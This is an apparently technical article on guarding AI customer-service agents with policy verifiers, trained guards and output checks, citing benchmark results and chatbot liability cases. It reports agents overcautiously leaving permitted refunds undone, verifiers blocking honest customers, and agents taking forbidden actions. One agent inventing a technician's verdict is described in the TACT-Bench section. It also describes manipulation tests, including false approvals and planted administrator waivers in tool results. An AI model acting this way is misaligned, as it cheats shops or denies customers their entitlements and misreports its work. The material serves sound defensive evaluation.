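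Correct refusals rose slightly in the same test, from 22 to 23 of the 24 tasks. A shop that tested such a verifier only on dishonest customers would think it excellent, because its failure appears only when honest customers make requests.

Removing the full policy also hurt performance. When the verifier had only the conversation and the checklist, the success rate on single attempts at a change fell from 44% to 29%, and the share of proposed changes it blocked rose from 44% to 60%. Part of the difference is probably because any unmet checklist item forced a block in that run. With the policy but no checklist, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by only 2 points for each model. The checklist therefore seems to help, though the evidence for its separate contribution is weak.

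Having the agent review its own calls helped less than using a separate verifier in the researchers' test. They gave GPT-5.4 the same policy and checklist as the verifier and made it reconsider each change before it went through. Pass^4 rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% with the separate verifier. Both reviewers were the same model with the same material, so the verifier's advantage seems to come from separating the roles. The researchers tried only one model and one form of self-review.

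### What a block costs the customer

A block usually makes the conversation longer, because the agent has to ask another question or look something up. In airline tasks that needed a change, agents without a guard took 18 to 23 turns on average, counting messages from both sides. PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8 turns, and ToolGuard added 3.9 to 5.8.

The researchers credit PolicyGuard's remediation messages. ToolGuard returned a fixed error, and agents often retried blindly, whereas PolicyGuard named the missing step. That explanation is plausible, but PolicyGuard also read the conversation, and no test removed only the messages. The LEANGUARD experiment did isolate feedback after a block and found that it raised task completion by two points.

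Remediation doesn't make an agent follow every step. An agent might, for example, cancel the correct booking without opening it first. With PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 still skipped a required lookup before 29% of the changes that went through, compared with 34% without a guard. Sonnet's rate fell much more, from 15% to 4%.

The verifier also takes time. With GPT-5.4, a passing check took a median of 7.9 seconds, and the average conversation grew from 32 to 45 seconds. With Gemini, the average conversation grew from 68 to 112 seconds. The verifier added about one cent to the cost per conversation with GPT-5.4.

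Using the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini to check the full GPT-5.4 agent removed almost all of the delay. The median check took 2.6 seconds and the average conversation took 33 seconds. Pass^4 was 52%, halfway between the scores with no guard and with the full verifier, and the agent refused correctly in 22 of the 24 refusal tasks instead of all 24. A shop could use the smaller model for refunds to the original card and keep the larger one for gift cards and account changes.

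Weaker agents benefit more from the check because they make more mistakes. With GPT-5.4-mini as both agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 20% to 36%. With ToolGuard instead, it rose to 32%, but the agent failed all 26 tasks that needed a change.

### When the verifier is wrong

The researchers examined two calls that PolicyGuard should have stopped. In one, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference, but the booking software rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. In the other, it accepted the agent's claim that a particular flight existed on the requested date. The software rejected that call too, so neither mistake changed a booking.

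A refund tool without its own checks would have gone ahead. The verifier's instructions warn it about the customer's claims, but both errors came from trusting the agent. A dishonest customer could exploit this by getting the agent to repeat a false claim as fact. The shop should therefore tell the verifier to treat the agent's statements as unproven too, unless a tool result supports them.

Wrongful blocks occurred partly because the verifier applied the checklist too literally. In one Gemini task, the customer confirmed the changes and the payment in a full sentence, but the verifier blocked the action because the answer was not the single word "yes". In another, it blocked the action because the agent had not formally offered travel insurance, even though the customer had already declined insurance. The agent completed both tasks in all four runs without a guard, but with PolicyGuard it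 completed the first in only one run and the second in two.

The checklists contained errors. When the researchers compared them with the airline policy by hand, they found 34 of the 43 requirements in full and 8 in part. The checklists omitted the ban on changing cabin after the passenger has flown part of the trip. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy, and the checklists gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. The verifier also receives the policy, which limits the damage, but it may still miss a conflict between the two. A second model reviewed the checklists and missed these errors, so a person should check the checklists too.

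### Three attempts to mislead the verifier

The researchers repeated the 24 refusal tasks with three kinds of manipulation, using GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the verifier. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent refused correctly in all four runs.

| False information | No guard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 100% |
| The customer says a supervisor approved the request | 75.0% | 87.5% |
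| The customer says the required steps are already complete | 70.8% | 95.8% |
| Text planted in tool results says an administrator waived the checks | 66.7% | 91.7% |

PolicyGuard did better than no guard every time, but all three kinds of manipulation made it less reliable. The differences between the three may be noise, since there were only 24 tasks and each is worth about 4 points. Still, the largest drop came from a claimed approval, which is what the customer with the $240 request relies on.

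Planted text could also mislead the verifier, because its instructions tell it to trust tool results and don't distinguish a purchase date from a note that someone has inserted into a record. The false waiver arrived in a tool result, but changes went through in only 2 of 96 runs with PolicyGuard, compared with 11 of 96 without it, and neither of the 2 seems to have been caused by the planted text. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the verifier dates, amounts and payment methods as separate fields and leaving out free text that customers can write.

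These tests used manipulation that was fixed in advance. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a version of PolicyGuard against customers who adapt, agents still failed in about 30% of conversations.

### PolicyGuard-4B

PolicyGuard relies on large general-purpose models and a long prompt. A company can instead train a small model to make the same kind of judgment. One example is PolicyGuard-4B, a four-billion-parameter model unrelated to PolicyGuard.

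*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a collection of almost 60,000 pairs, each matching a rule with a recording of an AI agent using a test website. The researchers started with 733 recordings from sites including a shop, a map and a forum. A model wrote rules that applied to the recordings, such as a ban on submitting a form with mandatory fields empty. People labelled a sample of the pairs to set the standard, and then a model labelled the pairs.

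PolicyGuard-4B takes a rule and a list of actions, such as clicks and form entries, and outputs only whether the actions break the rule. It doesn't process conversations between an agent and a customer or write remediation messages.

The trained model was right 90.1% of the time and took 22.5 milliseconds per example. Before training, it was right 69.0% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger general model, was right 90.5% of the time but took 305 milliseconds per example. Small differences at this level mean little, because people who relabelled a sample of the pairs agreed with only 89.8% of the original labels.

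Most of PolicyGuard-4B's errors are missed violations, often of rules about totals across several actions. A shop worried about many small refunds should therefore total them in code. General safety models did far worse on the same test. The Llama Guard models, for example, were right 42% to 58% of the time.

### AgentPolicyForge learns from executed calls

To train a guard for tool calls, a company needs examples of calls that follow its policy and calls that break it. AgentPolicyForge, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), labels examples by what the agent tried to do. The customer's message alone isn't a reliable guide, because the agent may respond to it with a harmless call. Shang and colleagues used AgentPolicyForge to build PolicyGym, a collection of training examples and tests.

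The process takes place in simulated companies, each with a database and tools that the researchers can reset:

1. The software fills in a rule template for one of the tools, for example "each transfer must not exceed $500".
2. A model playing the customer writes a request meant to produce either a permitted or a forbidden call.
3. An agent that hasn't seen the policy proposes a call.
4. The software runs the call on a fresh copy of the database and records what happens.
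5. A model labels the call, using the policy and the recorded result. Separate code checks the rule too, and the researchers discard cases the code can't decide.

The label for a call comes from comparing it with the policy. Running the call shows whether it works and what it changes, but a forbidden transfer can succeed as easily as a permitted one. The guard decides before the call runs, so it can use only the request, the proposed call, the policy, the tool's description and any other data available at that point.

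Shang and colleagues trained a guard based on the open model Qwen3-14B in ten rounds. After each round, they generated new requests and added to the training data both violations the guard had missed and calls it had wrongly blocked, keeping violations and permitted calls equally common. They also gave the model playing the customer new manipulation strategies that had worked in training. Updating the strategies lowered the attack success rate to 8.2%, compared with 10.8% when they stayed the same.

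PolicyGym covers ten kinds of rule, including limits on amounts, access only to one's own records, restricted hours and required approval above a certain amount. Every forbidden call in the tests uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a guard can't succeed by memorising which tools are off limits.

The approval rule checks only that the call has an approval field with a value in it. If the customer with the $240 request convinced the agent, the agent could fill in that field itself, and the call would count as compliant.

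### How the trained guard compares

The main test had 1,070 cases, half of them with a forbidden call. The table shows how often a forbidden call ran and how often the system refused or blocked a legitimate request.

| System | Forbidden call ran | Legitimate request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% |
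| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Clef-Flash | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The trained guard let the fewest forbidden calls through, but Haiku came close without special training and stopped fewer legitimate requests. PolicyGuard-4B had the lowest false alarm rate of the guards but missed about a third of the violations. Its results hardly changed when it judged a complete list of the agent's actions instead of one call at a time, so the input format doesn't explain the missed violations.

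Which guard is better for a shop depends on the size of its refunds. Suppose the agent proposed all 1,000 refunds in the earlier example, 20 of them forbidden, and these rates carried over. The trained guard would stop about 5 more forbidden refunds than PolicyGuard-4B, but also about 46 more legitimate ones. At $8 each, the extra false alarms would cost around $370. Stopping the extra forbidden refunds would save about $1,170 if they were for $240 each, but only about $73 if they were for $15.

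All the guards in the table judged calls from an agent that didn't have the policy. A shop would normally give the agent the policy and also run a guard, but Shang and colleagues didn't test that combination. If the errors were independent, a forbidden call would get past both the agent with the policy and the trained guard 1.2% of the time (0.148 × 0.082), and together they would stop about 16% of legitimate requests. The true share of forbidden calls that get through is probably higher, because the errors are likely to overlap.

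### Flagging a call without blocking it

The trained guard assigns each call one of five levels: pass, monitor, verify, modify or block. In the table, only a block stopped the call.

Much of the benefit from training came from the guard blocking forbidden calls that it would previously have marked only for verification. Qwen3-14B flagged 96.7% of forbidden calls at the "verify" level or above before training and 96.8% after, so its ability to notice violations hardly improved.

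The trained and untrained versions of the guard differ less if every flag counts as a block. Forbidden calls then run in 3.2% of cases before training and 3.0% after, and the share of legitimate requests blocked falls from 14.6% to 12.5%. A shop with staff to review flagged refunds could therefore get much of the protection from the untrained model. Training is more useful to a shop that has no reviewers and must rely on the guard alone.

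### Rules and tools the guard hasn't seen

A shop could write most of PolicyGym's rules as code, because the researchers needed code to check the cases and each violation had to be visible in a single call. These requirements exclude conditions such as whether the customer agreed, which are the best reason to use a model. Shang and colleagues recommend using code where a complete check exists, and they didn't compare their guard with such checks. Their results are most relevant to a company that has a written policy but hasn't yet turned it into code.

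The guard performed well on simulated companies from groups absent from its training, where 7.9% of forbidden calls ran and it blocked 5.9% of legitimate requests, though these companies used the same rule templates as those in training. In a small trial with a different simulator, training reduced missed violations from 20% to 2%, but the guard blocked 48% of permitted calls, up from 34%. A shop should therefore first test a trained guard on its own past refunds, as it would a new rule.

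## Checks on what the agent says and sends

An agent can promise a refund, misstate the return policy or reveal another customer's address without making any state-changing call. Guards on tool calls miss these mistakes, so the shop also needs an output check.

### The Air Canada ruling

The best-known case of a chatbot misstating a policy is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. After a grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It said that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline wouldn't refund the difference.

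The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, because customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

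The ruling has a narrow basis. It settled a small claim, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a misleading statement and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf. It rejected a defence based on Air Canada's contract terms because the airline never produced them. The ruling also doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model, because the airline gave no information about how it worked.

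Reliance matters when the customer is dishonest. Moffatt bought tickets because of the chatbot's answer, but the customer asking for $240 on day 45 bought the goods long before any promise. Someone who invented an approval would also probably struggle to show reasonable reliance. An honest customer who received the same promise might rely on it by spending the money before it arrived.

### Later rulings and official guidance

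In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany also held a company responsible for its chatbot's answers. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot described its two managing directors as medical specialists. Both are doctors, but neither has specialist training, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. The company's website had never made these claims. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, but the court treated its answers as the company's own commercial conduct.

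The court treated the company's own fix as part of the evidence that it controlled the chatbot. After the complaint, Aesthetify added an instruction to the chatbot's prompt and a filter that suppresses the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist) in replies. Such a filter is quick to install but crude. The website had at some point advertised staff doctors who did hold specialist titles, and the filter kept the chatbot from mentioning those titles too. Checking each claimed title against a staff list would avoid this problem.

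DLA Piper (2026) considers the Hamm and Air Canada cases early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content. The German judgment may not stand, however. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists it as not final as of June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed. In a separate German case about Google's AI search summaries, the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

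By contrast, City News Service reports that a Chinese court found a chatbot's promise to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong wasn't binding, because an AI can't make a legally recognised expression of intent. But the defendant had developed a general AI service, so the ruling is weak support for a shop that puts an agent in charge of refunds.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance also calls for regular human review of the agent's exchanges with customers.

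The CMA warns against misleading customers by omission and making it hard for them to use their rights. Output checks should therefore examine refusals as well as promises. For example, an agent might tell a customer who reports a faulty product on day 45 that the 30-day limit has passed. The customer may still have a legal right to a remedy, but a refusal doesn't trigger an action check.

### When the agent promises a blocked refund

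In the running example, the refund agent proposes a $240 gift card and the action check blocks it. The agent still drafts the reply "Your $240 gift card is on its way." The shop hasn't lost any money, but if the reply goes out, the customer will have a written promise of the gift card.

To catch this, the output check has to compare each statement with the right source. The table shows how it could handle several statements the agent might make in this conversation.

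| Statement in the draft | Compare with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your $240 gift card is on its way" | Result of the refund call | False, because the action check blocked it |
| "An earlier agent approved it" | Log of exceptions | Unsupported, because there is no entry |
| "Gift cards arrive by email within an hour" | Policy text | True in general, but misleading here |
| "I'll make sure you get it by Friday" | Promises the agent may make | Not permitted |
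| "Your order is 45 days old and our limit is 30" | Order record and policy text | Correct |

A language model can extract the statements, because an agent can word a promise in many ways. For the first statement, it would return four fields: refund, already sent, $240, gift card. Ordinary code can then search the payment records for a completed refund with those details. It finds none, so it stops the reply.

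The check then sends the agent a remediation message, for example that no refund has gone through and that the agent should explain the date limit and offer to search for the approval. The new draft goes through the same check. If it fails too, the application can send a fixed text or transfer the customer to a person. The application should keep rejected drafts out of the conversation history, or the agent may later read its own false statement and conclude that the shop has already paid.

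Conversely, if a refund succeeds but the agent reports that it failed, an honest customer may claim it again by phone.

A check that has only the policy text can't detect either mistake, because both depend on what happened to this refund. Another option that NVIDIA describes for its NeMo Guardrails library is a commercial model that scores each reply's trustworthiness based on how uncertain the answer seems. A support system can send low-scoring replies to a person. This may catch guesses, but it has the same weakness against false stories as other confidence scores.

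### Promises the agent has no authority to make

Some promises are harder to recognise than a false report of a refund. Quinn, a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, exactly what he still owed on it. The Autopian reports that he then asked for $28,000, and that Quinn allegedly replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in that day. Moments later, a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) reports that the dealership honoured the offer after media scrutiny.

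A check that reads only the reply would probably pass "Sounds reasonable", because the phrase contains no amount and no word such as "refund" or "promise". The check also needs the customer's previous message, which contains the $28,000 figure.

The shop can make unauthorised offers easier to detect by requiring every offer to come from its software. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) shows a simulated conversation about missing items with the food delivery company's chatbot. The chatbot calls a tool that previews a resolution, then offers the customer a $55 refund, $55 in credits, or a new delivery with $10 in credits. Code can compare these amounts with the tool's result and stop any offer that isn't in it. The tool still has to apply the refund policy correctly, because the check would pass a wrong amount that came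 from the tool.

Whether an unauthorised offer binds the company is a separate legal question. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a Syracuse University law journal article, discusses it in terms of apparent authority, the idea that a business can be bound by someone it has allowed to appear authorised. In the article's example, a chat assistant offered a customer 80% off, and the customer then placed an order worth over £8,000. The facts come from a Reddit post, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

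### DoorDash's two-stage check

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, describe an output check that DoorDash used on live replies. The chatbot answered questions from the company's delivery workers with the help of articles it retrieved from a knowledge base. DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated guard model, but it was slow and used too many tokens to be affordable. The team replaced it with two stages:

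1. Software compares the draft with segments of the relevant articles, measuring how similar they are in meaning. If the draft closely matches a segment, it passes.
2. Otherwise, a language model receives the draft, the articles and the conversation. It judges whether the articles support the reply, whether the reply fits the conversation and whether it complies with company policy.

When a reply fails a check, the system can generate a new one and check it again, which makes the user wait longer. Jia and colleagues suggest passing some of these cases to human agents instead, since relatively few replies are problematic.

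They report that the check reduced hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't give the original rates or the false alarm rate. A 90% reduction would leave hallucinations in 50 of every 10,000 replies if the original rate was 5%, or in 10 if it was 1%.

The first stage also limits what the second can catch, because the system blocks a reply only if both stages flag it. If the similarity check flags 90% of bad replies and the language model catches 90% of those, the system blocks 81% of bad replies. Requiring both flags also reduces false alarms.

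Similarity is a risky test for refund rules. "You can return this within 60 days" closely resembles "You can return this within 30 days", and adding or removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its wording. A shop that copies this design should compare numbers, dates and conditions separately, or send every reply about money to the second stage.

DoorDash's newer work has concentrated on preventing false statements rather than filtering them. In *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that early versions of a later chatbot sometimes misread a data field or suggested a policy that didn't exist. They suspected that the prompt contained too much raw data, so they added a layer that condenses earlier tool results into a structured summary. They tried dozens of versions, because some left out important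 details and others were still too cluttered. Hallucinations fell by 90% in simulated conversations, and the improvement carried over to real ones.

The team measures quality with more than 50 automated evaluations. In each, a language model answers a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot stated a fact that no tool result supports. People first label a sample of conversations, and the developers revise the question until the model's answers agree well enough with the human labels. These evaluations run on simulated conversations before a release and then monitor live traffic, so they help find faults but don't hold back individual replies.

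A company has to judge an agent's words and actions separately. The $55 refund conversation passed the evaluation for hallucinations but failed the one for policy-compliant action. An agent can truthfully describe a refund it should never have issued, and it can also describe one that a guardrail has blocked.

### Personal data and tone

A pattern rule can find an email address in a reply but can't determine whose it is. The shop could compare every email address, phone number and card number in the draft with the logged-in customer's profile and remove any that don't match. This check would miss "your sister's allergy tablets arrived on Tuesday", which reveals a pharmacy purchase but has no recognisable format for a rule to match.

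It is safer to keep such data away from the agent. The order lookup should return only the logged-in customer's orders. OpenAI's Agents SDK also lets developers add a check that runs after a tool and replaces a result containing sensitive data before the agent receives it. Developers should be careful with this check on a refund tool, because replacing the result doesn't reverse the payment, and the agent may conclude that the refund failed and try again.

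None of these measures helps once an impostor has got into the account, because the details in the reply then match the profile.

Tone problems are usually less urgent. The chatbot in the $55 example passed on empathy but failed for being verbose, repetitive and robotic. Stopping every stiff reply would make customers wait, and the new reply might be no warmer. A shop can check each reply for insults and threats before sending it, and review other aspects of tone later in a sample of conversations.

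### Streamed text and voice

Many chat applications stream a reply, showing the words as the model generates them. OpenAI's output checks run on the agent's final output, so the customer may read the reply before a tripwire fires. The application can avoid this by holding the text back until the checks finish.

Suppose the agent writes a reply of four sentences, one per second, and a check takes one second. If the application holds the whole reply, the customer sees nothing for five seconds. If it checks each sentence as soon as it is complete, the first appears after two seconds and the last after five, provided the checks can run while the agent is still writing.

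Checking by sentence works even better for voice, because speaking usually takes longer than generating text. If a reply has four sentences and each takes four seconds to say, the last three will have passed their checks before the agent finishes saying the first. The caller notices only the initial one-second delay. Some voice models produce audio directly, though, so the check has to rely on a transcript that may arrive late or contain mistakes.

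The drawback is that a sentence's meaning can depend on the next one. "You'll get the full $240 back" is a false promise on its own, but it may be acceptable if the agent continues "if we find the approval in our records". A check can include earlier sentences but not those the agent hasn't written yet. The shop can reduce this problem by telling the agent to put conditions first.

The application can also deliver the reply immediately and correct it if it fails the check. This is the fastest option, but the customer may act on the reply or save it before the correction arrives. Moffatt's evidence included a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. On the phone, the caller may hang up before hearing the correction. If the reply disclosed another customer's address, a correction can't undo the disclosure.

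A shop could check ordinary replies one sentence at a time and hold the whole reply when the conversation involves a refund, a claimed approval or an account change. The software can report a refund's outcome with a fixed sentence based on the payment record, so the agent doesn't have to word it. While a voice agent waits for the result, it can say it is checking the request, but it shouldn't say it is processing the refund.

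### Emails and transcripts

Support agents may also send messages outside the chat, which can reach people who never contacted the company. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes De Ceukelaire's security tests of such agents, which earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting faults. Some features for emailing customers their chat transcripts could send unwanted, deceptive messages to other people from the company's support address. Some agents also disclosed other customers' data. The tests show that these faults exist in real systems, but not how common they are.

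A message like this is dangerous because it really comes from the company, so the recipient has good reason to trust it. In April 2026, the support software company HelpCrunch (2026) added an option to send transcripts from a client's own domain instead of HelpCrunch's, so that customers would recognise the sender. This helps honest customers, but it also makes it more important to check the recipient and contents.

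*Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take, including sending email, and to ask the vendor how it verifies who is asking. People can forge the sender's address on an email, so the address doesn't prove who sent it.

The shop should treat sending any email as a state-changing call, as it would sending a password-reset link. An action check can restrict transcripts to an address the account holder has already verified and limit how many the agent sends. The email can contain fixed text and a link to the conversation, which the customer must log in to read, and omit anything the customer typed. This also keeps personal details out of an inbox that someone else may read.

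Refund confirmations need a similar restriction. The payment system should send them, and only after it has recorded a completed refund. Then the customer who asked for $240 can't get a confirmation email by persuading the agent to write one.

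## How layered guards fare against persistent manipulation

TACT-Bench, a shop benchmark from Hashemi Rad and colleagues at Purdue University and the University at Albany, includes dishonest customers who can answer a refusal with a new story. Most guardrail tests leave this out. The researchers also ran versions of ToolGuard and PolicyGuard against the same customers, which makes the benchmark the most direct test of how guards handle persistent manipulation.

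### How TACT-Bench works

The agent works for a simulated shop with 33 tools, a database and a written policy. The researchers wrote 17 manipulation attempts by hand, one for each scenario family, and 23 honest requests to match them. They started each attempt from a scheme a real customer might try and made sure the policy explicitly forbids what the customer wants, so an agent that gives in breaks a rule in its own instructions.

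Software made eight more copies of each task with different names, addresses and order numbers. That gives 153 manipulative and 207 honest conversations per model, but the copies repeat the same 17 ideas, so they add less evidence than the same number of new tasks would.

GPT-5.6 plays the customer. It receives a persona, a cover story, a hidden goal and a list of tactics to work through as the agent resists. Unlike CRAFT, it can't read the policy and has to find the limits by asking. If every tactic fails, the customer settles for something the policy allows, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account, which the agent is then supposed to provide.

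A conversation counts as a failure if the agent calls a forbidden tool or if the final database differs from the one correct handling would have produced. The comparison is exact except for free text, such as the reason on a support ticket, where GPT-4.1 judges whether two descriptions record the same facts. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 91% of the time.

Agents failed in 39.3% of conversations when GPT-5.6 played a customer with planned tactics, and in 20.5% when it had the same goal and facts but no planned tactics. The prepared customers sent 8.7 messages on average and the unprepared ones 4.5. The strongest of three published persuasion methods, which leads up to the forbidden request through smaller ones, produced failures in 25.2%. The 95% interval for the gap between that method and the planned tactics is wide, from −0.2 to 29.2 points, because there are only 17 families to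 compare.

Longer conversations alone don't seem to make the agents fail more often. Spreading the same requests over more, shorter messages slightly lowered the failure rate for both models tested this way. A commanding tone raised the failure rate by 6.5 points for Mistral Large 3 but not for GPT-5.6.

Which model plays the customer matters a little. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played that role, the average failure rate for three of the agents was 3.4 points lower, and their ranking stayed the same.

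### Forbidden actions and unfinished service

The table splits the failures of agents without a guard into taking a forbidden action and not carrying out a permitted alternative, for example because the agent keeps refusing after the customer has dropped the scheme. It then gives the total failure rate with each guard. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Forbidden or unauthorised action | Alternative not completed | Total, no guard | Total, ToolGuard | Total, PolicyGuard |
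|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 48.4% | 36.6% | 35.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.5% | 23.5% | 47.1% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.5% | 19.0% | 42.5% | 30.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 12.4% | 23.5% | 35.9% | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.4% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 27.4% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 22.1% | 28.2% | 26.7% | 25.3% |
| Mean | 17.3% | 22.0% | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |

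The models differ by a factor of four in how often they do something forbidden, but they leave the permitted part of the task undone at about the same rate. Opus failed in 42 of 149 conversations and made a forbidden call in only nine of those 42. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so the table is a poor guide to how often current agents give in to manipulation.

Unfinished cases are more common than the 22% figure suggests. In nine of the 17 families, the agent only has to refuse. The other eight end with a change the agent should make, and agents left that change undone in nearly half of those conversations.

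The shop loses no money in these cases, but a customer may not get a refund they are owed. Suppose a customer of the invented shop asks on day 10 to be refunded to a new gift card, argues, and then accepts a refund to the original card. The policy allows that refund, and the customer's earlier persistence is no reason to withhold it.

Some families were far harder than others. All three open models nearly always accepted a return after the deadline, and the three commercial models never did. But the commercial models failed every time in two other families. In one, the customer tries to change the account's recovery email and then reset the password. In the other, the customer wants a refund for a marketplace item without sending it back.

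The answer key for that refund is debatable. The researchers reused the account from the matching honest request, so the account already has an approval that matches the refund in every field. Only the conversation shows that the customer shouldn't get the money. In the invented shop, an approval exists if the log has a matching entry, so the agent would be right to pay. Nine of Opus's 42 failures come from this family.

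### What the two guards stopped

For this test, the researchers wrote ToolGuard's rules and PolicyGuard's checklists by hand. Both guards gave the agent a reason for each block, but only PolicyGuard's verifier read the conversation.

ToolGuard cut the share of conversations with a forbidden or unauthorised action from 17.3% to 8.4%, and PolicyGuard cut it to 6.6%. Unfinished service rose slightly, to 22.5% with ToolGuard and 23.3% with PolicyGuard, so the total failure rate fell by only 8.4 and 9.4 percentage points. Even a guard that stopped every forbidden call would probably leave the total above 20%, because an agent that refuses too much may never propose a call for the guard to examine.

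A guard can prevent few failures in a model that rarely breaks the policy. Opus had 42 failures without a guard, 39 with ToolGuard and 37 with PolicyGuard, although the number of scored conversations also fell from 149 to 146. When the researchers repeated part of the test three times for GPT-5.6 and Gemini, the failure rate varied by one or two percentage points between runs, so a change of that size for a single model may be noise.

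The averages are more reliable but still imprecise. If the 17 families are treated as a sample of a wider range of schemes, the 95% interval for the average reduction in failures is 0.8 to 18.1 points with ToolGuard and 2.9 to 17.8 with PolicyGuard. Both guards very likely help, but the test can't show which prevents more failures.

ToolGuard and PolicyGuard can block the same call for different reasons. In one case, a customer claimed loyalty points for someone else's receipt, and the agent tried to credit them. ToolGuard blocked the call because neither the payment card nor the phone number on the receipt belonged to the customer. PolicyGuard blocked it because its verifier found that the agent had never looked up the receipt and had only the customer's word.

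Without the conversation, ToolGuard misses some violations of the password reset policy. The policy lets the agent send a reset link to a verified address on the account unless the customer has just said that they can no longer get into that inbox.

Records can also become unreliable during the conversation. In one transcript, a customer reported a small tear in a $1,899 sofa and acted as though a required inspection had already happened. The unguarded agent shipped a replacement and let the customer keep the original. It gave a technician's verdict of total loss as the reason, though no technician had visited. A later check of this order would find a documented justification. The shop should therefore keep fields the agent can write separate from findings staff enter, and let only the staff findings satisfy a rule.

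### A score that counts honest customers too

An agent that refuses everyone would resist every manipulation. To prevent it from getting a good score, Hashemi Rad and colleagues pair each manipulative conversation with honest requests from the same scenario family. Let r be 1 if the agent handles the manipulative conversation safely and explicitly refuses the forbidden part, and 0 otherwise. Let c be the share of the matched honest requests that it completes. Over N manipulative conversations, the paired score is

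(r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + r_N c_N) / N.

Suppose an agent faces three attempts:

| The customer wants | Agent refuses | Honest customers served | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund on a new gift card | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| A free replacement for a "missing" item | Yes | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Someone else's pharmacy purchases | No | 1 of 1 | 0 |

The agent refuses two of three attempts (67%), but its paired score is 1.5 out of 3 (50%). If it refused all three and served no honest customers, its refusal rate would be 100% and its paired score zero.

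Without a guard, the six models averaged 54.7%. ToolGuard raised the average by 8.6 points to 63.3%, and PolicyGuard raised it by 2.0 points to 56.8%. The interval for PolicyGuard's gain runs from −4.3 to 7.9 points, so PolicyGuard may have made no difference. Opus's score rose from 66.4% to 67.8% with ToolGuard and fell to 63.7% with PolicyGuard.

The guards' effect on honest customers explains the gap. Each guard ran in 1,242 honest conversations across all six models. ToolGuard blocked a call in 32 of them, and in every case the agent had proposed something the task didn't authorise. Without a guard, the open models had broken the policy on 4% to 7% of honest requests, so these blocks often corrected the agent. The share of honest requests completed rose from 92.7% to 95.6%.

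PolicyGuard blocked at least one call in 307 honest conversations (24.7%). Many of those blocks only delayed a permitted call until a required step, such as the customer's confirmation, was complete. But in 101 conversations (8.1%), it never approved a call that the agent should have made, and 100 of those customers didn't get what they were entitled to. The share of honest requests completed fell to 85.9%.

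In one of these conversations, the shop had already approved a refund and recorded the approval on the customer's account. The agent found the entry and read the details back to the customer, who clearly confirmed them. The verifier recognized that the entry existed but required separate proof that the claim review behind it had taken place. It blocked the refund three times, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. The policy treats the entry as the record of a completed review, and a sentence saying so in the checklist might have prevented the mistake.

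A trial with Opus suggests that the checklist makes the verifier stricter in general. Without it, the number of honest conversations in which the verifier never approved a permitted call fell from 17 to nine, while the failure rate in manipulative conversations rose from 25.3% to 26.5%, a difference of two conversations. The researchers kept the checklist because results on their main measures were slightly better with it. A shop that gives more weight to serving honest customers could reasonably leave it out.

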